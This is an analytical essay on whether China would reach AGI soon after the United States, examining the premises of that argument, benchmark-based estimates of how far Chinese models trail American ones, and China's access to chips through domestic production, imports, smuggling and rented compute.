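# Would China reach AGI soon after the United States? The inevitability argument and US strategy

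## The argument and the claims it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. American and Chinese companies are both trying to build one, and American politicians and executives commonly describe the effort as a race. The inevitability argument is that China will almost certainly get AGI soon after the United States does, so American strategists should plan for a world in which both countries have it.

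Few of the people who rely on the argument set it out in full. As a list of premises it looks something like this:

1. Chinese laboratories are close behind the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not.
2. China can get enough compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. It has to do so in spite of export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips, and the sale of chipmaking equipment, to China.
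3. Know-how keeps passing from the leading labs to their followers, by routes that run from published papers to theft. The general word for this is diffusion. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
4. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work of building better AI systems, does not open a gap that China cannot bridge.
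5. China's leaders would choose to build AGI, and nobody would stop them.

The observation that Chinese labs are close behind is about the present. Much of the evidence for it comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Chinese companies are among the main providers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models three to twelve months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

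Everything else on the list is a forecast, and informed people doubt parts of it. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if AI can improve AI, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until followers can no longer close it, though this warning is about middle powers, not China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best human minds. In response to a similar view, researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, say that Beijing funds several routes to AGI while also spreading existing AI through its economy.

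### Who has made it, and who disputes it

In November 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern posed the argument as a challenge, in response to the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a China quietly confident that it could keep up. In the thread, reproduced in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024), Gwern took Hsu to mean that Beijing had no crash programme for AGI and would let the Americans spend the money, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply. If so, the United States would win easily, but by a year or two at most.

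Once the United States has AGI, every rival knows that it is possible, knows more and more about how to build it, can borrow, steal or imitate the American system, and has a reason to hurry. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* draws a comparison with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who carried on after it became obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. Their success guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too. On this view, supporters of a race should explain what they would do with a year's lead.

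Hsu objected to part of this. In a clarification that a commenter copied under Larks's post, Hsu said that Chinese government and industry do plan together to stay at the frontier of AI. If so, Gwern underestimated how hard China was trying, and the American lead might be shorter than a year.

In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told an Amazon Web Services event in Washington that China was not years behind: "maybe they're 3-6 months", as Alper (2025) reported for Reuters in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then explained that Sacks had meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later, out of office, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns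 US could lose AI race to China*. Both times, Sacks treated the short lead as a reason to regulate less, because "every month counts", and never concluded that coming first was pointless.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Sacks's first estimate. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, published in October 2025, he asked what would happen to put the winner in a categorically different position if both countries are going to reach AGI, perhaps as little as six months apart. He also asked how anyone would know that a lab had reached AGI, and whether AGI was the right finish line at all, given how much of China's effort goes into robots and factories.

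Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already offered an answer to the question about the six months in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from 2024. It argues that, once superintelligence exists, billions of automated scientists could make a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than a decade. It compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress becomes explosive. A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)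 records a further claim, made by some who expect such an advantage, that beyond a certain point the leader could keep it indefinitely.

This claim faces serious objections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can hide, randomise and use decoys, and the attacker can never rehearse an actual strike. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power through particular uses, some of which may prove unworkable.

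But Aschenbrenner does not dispute that China can follow. He expects it to be able to build more power stations and data centres than the United States, and to steal the key algorithms from American labs with poor security. So his disagreement with Gwern is about how much a leader could do in the months before the follower arrives, and whether Washington can lengthen that lead by locking down the labs. For anyone who thinks six months could settle the balance of power, it still matters who is first, even if China is only six months behind.

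### Three readings of "China will get it too"

The sentence can mean that China will get AGI eventually, that it will get AGI within a stated period (say, a year after the United States), or that it will get AGI whatever the United States does. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The claim that China would eventually reach AGI is easy to believe. China has capable researchers, a chip industry and plenty of money, and once an American system exists, it would also have proof that AGI can be built. Its companies have matched American models before. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the claim would still be true if China arrived ten years later, a delay several times longer than the lead that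 Aschenbrenner thinks would be decisive.

A claim that China would reach AGI within a stated period after the United States also needs evidence on how fast a follower catches up, and on whether that speed will hold as the models change.

"Whatever the United States does" extends the claim to every policy Washington might adopt, including those nobody has tried. The short lags on record all come from years when American companies sold access to their models, chips reached China in some quantity, and lab security was, by Aschenbrenner's account, weak enough to make infiltration trivial. They are evidence of how quickly China follows under those conditions, but poor evidence of how quickly it would follow if the United States closed off the chips and secured the labs. Further short lags under the old conditions would not change that.

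Several people who accept that China is close reject the "whatever" reading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that whether Chinese companies keep making near-frontier models depends on how many chips they can get. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that Chinese labs are not far behind in model intelligence, and that America's task is to decide not to make catching up easier. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the ease of catching up as one of three uncertainties beneath all AI strategy, alongside whether AI is heading for superintelligence and whether China is really racing. Two possible answers to each give eight possible futures, and they note that American decisions, particularly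 on export controls, help determine which one arrives. Jake Sullivan also has a stake, because he was national security adviser when the Biden administration imposed its chip controls. These interests are a reason to discount the claims, but they don't change the logical point that if the lag responds to policy, policymakers can't treat it as fixed.

Even Gwern's version does not support the strongest reading. In it, China rushes to build AGI because it has seen an American one, so the date of the Chinese system depends on an American choice to build and demonstrate AGI. Sullivan and Feldman likewise expect that China, if it had been holding back, would "flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

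How much of this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Preparing for the case in which both countries have AGI is sensible even if that case is only fairly likely, but assuming that case and giving up on affecting the lag requires something close to the "whatever" reading. CNAS keeps to the modest version. It stipulates that AGI is coming and works through four phases: both states pursuing it, one on the cusp of it, one possessing it alone, and both having it.

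### A lag needs a threshold

How soon China would reach AGI after the United States depends on what counts as AGI. The definition at the head of this section follows common usage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has nearly the same one. But Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* sets out four prominent definitions with different thresholds. Google DeepMind's requires the level of the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and has a higher grade, "expert AGI", at the 90th percentile. Geoffrey Hinton's requires AI at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors divided human cognition into ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale, where 100% is the human level.

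The choice of definition matters because models are now near at least some of these thresholds. They already do a good deal of expert work, and assessments of whether they are AGI conflict. In early 2026, Todd concluded that AGI had not arrived, partly because models could not learn from experience beyond about a week's worth of context. Later that year, the analyst firm Forrester argued in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's Astra model crosses its bar for self-learning, "but just barely", since what the model learns disappears when the run ends. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, whose contract gives the term legal consequences, that an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. China's lag can already be counted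 if the US has reached AGI, as it has by Forrester's definition, but by OpenAI's own definition the US may not have reached it yet.

The choice of threshold also changes how large a capability gap a given lag represents. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is the Automated Coder, which automates the engineering work of an AI lab, and the second is an AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. Gan sets capability at 0 for the first milestone and 1 for the second, and assumes that a leader at full speed needs eighteen months to go from one to the other. Because progress accelerates, the leader takes about fifteen months to reach the halfway mark and about three to do the rest. A follower six months behind is about 0.06 short of the first milestone when the leader reaches it. If the lag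 is still six months when the leader reaches the second, the follower is where the leader was at month twelve, which is less than halfway, so the gap has grown to more than 0.5. These numbers are assumptions for a worked scenario, not estimates of any country, but a constant lag produces a widening gap whenever progress accelerates.

It may be impossible to date the arrival of AGI. CNAS points out that its emergence might be neither discrete nor observable, so Washington and Beijing could disagree about which phase they are in. For practical purposes, a narrower milestone is safer to use than "AGI". Todd suggests several, including AI that can automate AI research, which could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs. If it does, the event that matters most for a lead would come before AGI as ordinarily defined.

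### How five likely premises combine

Suppose that each of the five premises is 90% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is better than even but far from "almost certainly". For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would have to be about 99% likely.

But the premises are not independent. Chinese labs are close today partly because they have had some compute and a lot of other people's know-how, so their closeness is evidence on both counts, at least at today's scale. Some premises also make others less likely. If China looks close and determined, Washington has a reason to tighten the chip rules. The chance that all five premises hold cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one does. If each is 90% likely, the combined chance could be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

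A second correction favours the argument. China may not need every premise to hold, because some can stand in for others. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, and more of one makes up for less of the other. A follower that starts six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, with diffusion supplying 81% of its progress at the outset. With the leader's compute, it takes 4.4 months. Theft is the extreme case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very large lead is unlikely if labs cannot keep a well-resourced state from stealing their models and that state can use and improve them. Aschenbrenner also worries that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own runaway progress without having trained such a system itself.

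If the argument needs only ample compute or a good flow of know-how, rather than both, and each is still 90% likely and independent of the other, the chance of having at least one is 99%. The chance that the whole chain holds then rises to about 72%. That figure is probably too high, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A country with few chips could have the world's best automated AI researcher and be able to run only a small number of copies.

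## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that Chinese labs are close behind American ones. Estimates of the gap range from six weeks to fourteen months. Some of that spread reflects real changes over time, but much of it comes from what people choose to measure. In July 2026, one analyst estimated the gap for a single new Chinese model at six weeks, five months and eleven months, depending on the measure.

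### Turning scores into months

Test scores are in percentages or points, so they have to be converted to express the gap in months. The usual way is to take a Chinese model's score on its release date and look back to find when the best American model first reached that score. The time between the two dates is called the backward-looking lag.

Labs release models only every few weeks or months, so there is seldom an American model whose score exactly matches a Chinese one's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), describes ways to estimate the lag without an exact match. Using the American model that scored just below the Chinese one gives a longer lag, and using the one just above gives a shorter lag. Fitting trend lines to both countries' records and measuring the distance between the lines gives a steadier figure but hides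 sudden breaks.

The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. This one is a forecast. If the follower is *g* points behind, the leader has been gaining *v* points a year, and the follower will gain *w* points a year, then

backward-looking lag = *g* / *v*, and forward-looking lag = *g* / *w*.

A lag can be measured as the time since the leader had the follower's current score, or as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current score. The two measures agree only if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, a six-point gap is a lag of about five months by the first measure and about seven months by the second.

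The backward-looking lag also cannot grow by more than one day per day, however far the leader jumps ahead. If the leader releases a model that doubles its lead in points, the next day the backward-looking lag is only one day longer, because the follower still matches the same old American model, while the forward-looking lag may have doubled.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A lag on one test may only reflect what the trailing developer happened to train its models to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams, and it suits AI because few models have been tested on every benchmark.

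Each benchmark *b* gets two numbers. The difficulty, *D*, is the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, *a*, is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Each model *m* gets a single number, its capability *C*. The predicted score of the model on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The formula depends only on differences, so the scale needs fixed points. In Epoch's tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score exactly 130 and 150.

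An easy benchmark can make two models look level when a harder one would show a large gap. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 would score 98% and a model at 157 would score over 99%. On one with the same slope and a difficulty of 155, they would score 27% and 60%. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the seven points between these models represent about half a year of progress.

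A single score averages over specialities, so a model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at mathematics can score about the same as one with the opposite profile.

### What the measurements show

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The data for this comparison end in December 2025.

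The lags below come from the same calculation for newer models, using Epoch's scores from September 2026. They are interpolated between the American models that set records on release.

| Chinese model | Released (2026) | ECI | US frontier reached that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | October 2025 | 6.0 |
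| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | July 2025 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | November 2025 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | February 2026 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | February 2026 | 5.8 |

The best Chinese models got closer to the American ones during 2026, but the figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the lag between 3.8 and 7.3 months even if the American scores were exact.

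The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows each day between Chinese releases. On 15 July the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was Qwen3.7-Max, which by then was nearly eight months behind. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to about five months. Commentary tends to appear on launch days, when the lag is shortest.

The US government estimates a slightly longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. In its report of 1 May, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

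CAISI's method resembles Epoch's, but it assigns a difficulty to each question and omits the slope. On the resulting scale, a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times DeepSeek's odds.

Nearly all of that difference came from a few tests. DeepSeek almost matched GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 97% against 100%. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI found a similar pattern in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics set but trailed it on long software and hacking tasks (CAISI, 2025).

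The tests on which DeepSeek does worst are partly secret. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used are not public either. Developers can't train on answers they haven't seen, but outsiders also can't check whether the tasks are fair, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. CAISI did commit to its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores, so it couldn't have chosen them to fit the results. Epoch's index, which uses a different set of tests, also puts the lag for the same model at nine months, so the private tests don't seem to have inflated it.

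I would worry more about the choice of model.

Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed American models by only six months on Epoch's scores. Eight months is a sound estimate of DeepSeek's lag, but probably too long for China as a whole at that date.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a leaderboard of users' preferences. Users see two answers and vote for the one they like better, and the votes determine each model's rating. At ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Converting the gap into months would also require knowing how fast the ratings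 rise. The leaderboard shows that ordinary users can barely tell the models apart on the questions they ask, but the models could still differ greatly on other questions.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model in its tests, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks.

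### Kimi K3: six weeks, five months or eleven

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the leaderboard company Arena. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

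Moonshot's own results were fairly consistent with that reading. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills, biology or handling of very long documents.

The six-week figure comes from the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. Interpolation gives about 1.5. The trend lines for the two countries were further apart, at 2.9 months.

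The firm sets this index's weights by hand and gives 58% of the weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. K3 does best on these tasks, and developers can prepare a model for them using tests much like the published ones. The index doesn't adjust for some benchmarks being much harder than others, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

The capability index gives a longer lag because it does make that allowance. Using Epoch's first results and some of Moonshot's, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. This placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Hard mathematics lowered the score, because K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.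 Epoch later gave K3 a score of 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two models.

The eleven-month figure is a separate forecast of how long after Claude Mythos Preview's launch a Chinese model will match it. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for selected partners only, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after that launch, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. That date is less than eight months after K3's release, so the eleven-month figure is larger than the five-month one partly because it is counted from an earlier date. A projection from Moonshot's own record, which is steeper than the national one, reaches 161 on 23 December 2026.

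The two indexes also yield different projections. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines cross in late 2027 and China takes the lead, while on the capability index they never cross. Neither projection deserves much weight, since each extends lines fitted to a small number of releases.

CAISI has not published an estimate of how far K3 trails American models overall. It and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested only the model's hacking ability, which *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as significantly below that of the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top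 American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never gained full control of the program in 41 attempts, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

These differences are large, though they come from two tests of one skill, and they are hard to reconcile with the Axios headline. K3 had matched the frontier in building web pages and, according to scaling01, in writing fast code for AI chips, but it was far behind in breaking software.

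### The autumn of 2026

In his July analysis, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so good because American labs had better models they hadn't released, and that talk of Chinese models catching up would stop once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out.

On 23 October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model as K3 but much more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

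Over the next six weeks, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unless Artificial Analysis revised its index in between, the gap in points had roughly quadrupled. Because of the blind spot described earlier, K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag could have grown by only six weeks over the same period.

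Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The company said that it beat Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro on coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), ranks it first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 leading on the rest. The comparison apparently left out the newest American models. Outside testing raised the estimate of DeepSeek's lag from two months to eight, so Alibaba's own figures show what its model does well but can't establish how many months it trails American ones.

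### What biases the figures

Almost every published estimate of the lag compares release dates, but American labs don't release models as soon as they have them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Its restricted launch followed on 7 April, and Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from it, was released to the public on 9 June. If a Chinese lab matched that capability on 7 March 2027, it would be 12.4, 11 or 9 months behind, depending on which of the three dates is used. The date of staff access matters most in judging who has AGI, because a lab can use a model for its own research long before selling it.

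Chinese labs presumably hold models back before release too, and nobody outside the labs knows for how long. The lag between release dates therefore differs from the true gap only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add a month to the true gap and put K3 about six months behind rather than five.

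Tuning to public benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter, even if DeepSeek didn't cheat. A lab that can see which tests attract attention will build training tasks that resemble them, and distillation from American models may help most on the same kinds of task. American labs also tune to benchmarks, but a lab trying to match a published score has a clearer target than one trying to do something new.

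Differences in size and running cost are harder to judge. Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3, and scaling01 argues that American models also reason more efficiently, so they have an advantage even when scores are equal. But prices suggest that Chinese models may be cheaper to run. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low price may reflect a thin profit margin, however, and it doesn't show how many copies a country can run at once, which depends on its chips.

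A few biases make Chinese models look worse than they are. The British testers did little to get the best performance out of open-weight models and think they slightly underestimated them. Maier describes how Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, so a cyber test of that model would partly reflect the company's caution. Still, correcting for biases in both directions probably lengthens the estimated lag. For broad capability in the summer of 2026, a lag of six to nine months behind American labs' internal models seems a fair guess.

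### From past lags to a future threshold

The past gap between Chinese and American models is a decent guide if AGI is just a higher score on the same capability index. If AGI meant a score of 175, and conditions stayed as they were, the natural first guess would be that a Chinese lab would reach it within a year of an American one.

However, a backward-looking lag can be measured only for levels that Chinese models have already reached. When Epoch collected its September data, no Chinese model had matched the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in April. That wait had lasted only four months, which was not unusual, but a level that took China three years to reach would be missing from the average for those three years.

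AGI also requires skill at nearly all cognitive work, so when a follower reaches it depends on its slowest field. An average lag can hide a longer one in that field. K3 matched the frontier at web design but was more than seven months behind on research mathematics. A country in that position could trail by five months on the index and by a year or more on the last ability it needs.

Steady progress also doesn't show whether a lab can make a sudden jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and the institute warns that the four-to-seven-month lag it estimates does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3 had not done so three months later. Whether a Chinese lab can make such a jump depends less on how close its last model came than on the resources it has to build the next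 one, starting with chips.

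## How much computing power China can get

A Chinese lab that wants compute can buy Chinese chips, import American ones legally, smuggle them in, draw on stockpiles, or rent chips in another country. Several of the best Chinese models of 2026 apparently relied on rented chips, the source outsiders know least about. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

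### Five sources of chips

Huawei provides about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces domestically. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei is at the top of Epoch's confidence interval and Nvidia is at the bottom.

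Part of Huawei's AI chip output depends on stockpiled foreign memory. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it, and the best kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. China makes little HBM, but Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before US export controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. The chip counts in the table below are Epoch's, and the last column is calculated from its figures for each chip's speed.

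| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of the computing power in this year's chips depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out before the year ends. The smuggling figures are speculative, as Epoch acknowledges.

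Legal imports are harder to estimate. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Sales on that scale don't seem to have happened. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, so four customers buying their full allowance would add 300,000 H100-equivalents. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* projects that Huawei will have 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. If that were a share of computing power, all other suppliers, including Huawei's Chinese rivals, would provide about 590,000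 H100-equivalents. This is only a rough ceiling on legal imports, because the 60% may well be a share of revenue.

Trade records suggest that servers are being smuggled into China through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of an Nvidia B300, or fewer after paying for the rest of the server and the smuggler. In another case, cited by Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Total smuggling could be several times larger than these cases suggest.

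Until November 2026, American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent any number of chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. McGuire told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented capacity.

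### Lithography, yield and memory

Chipmakers print transistors with light, and the finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

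Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land roughly at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip yields only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI die. By the same calculation, the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship would yield 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre dies in its 2026 successor would yield 35%. SMIC's actual yields are secret, but the higher yield of smaller dies is probably why Huawei switched to them, even though the new chip has less processing power than the old one.

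Memory is the tightest limit for now. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei. Epoch expects that ratio to shrink to 11 by 2028, as CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month to 100,000. But Nvidia's chips, which now get less than three times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei's, will get nine times as much in 2028. Huawei would therefore still produce only about as much computing power that year as a million Nvidia H100 chips provide, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

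That 1% covers only chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out smuggled memory and the low-bandwidth chips that make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, so it is best read as a low estimate. Huawei's published plans include no further low-bandwidth chips, though they could change. Even in an implausible case where Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM, Epoch puts its output at only 11% of Nvidia's.

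Huawei's chips are also hard to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Evidence for faster growth

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire used 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000. Much of that output used TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the forecasters mostly missed how many of these parts Huawei had stockpiled. Still, if this year's estimates are as far off as McGuire's middle case was, Huawei's share would double to 8%.

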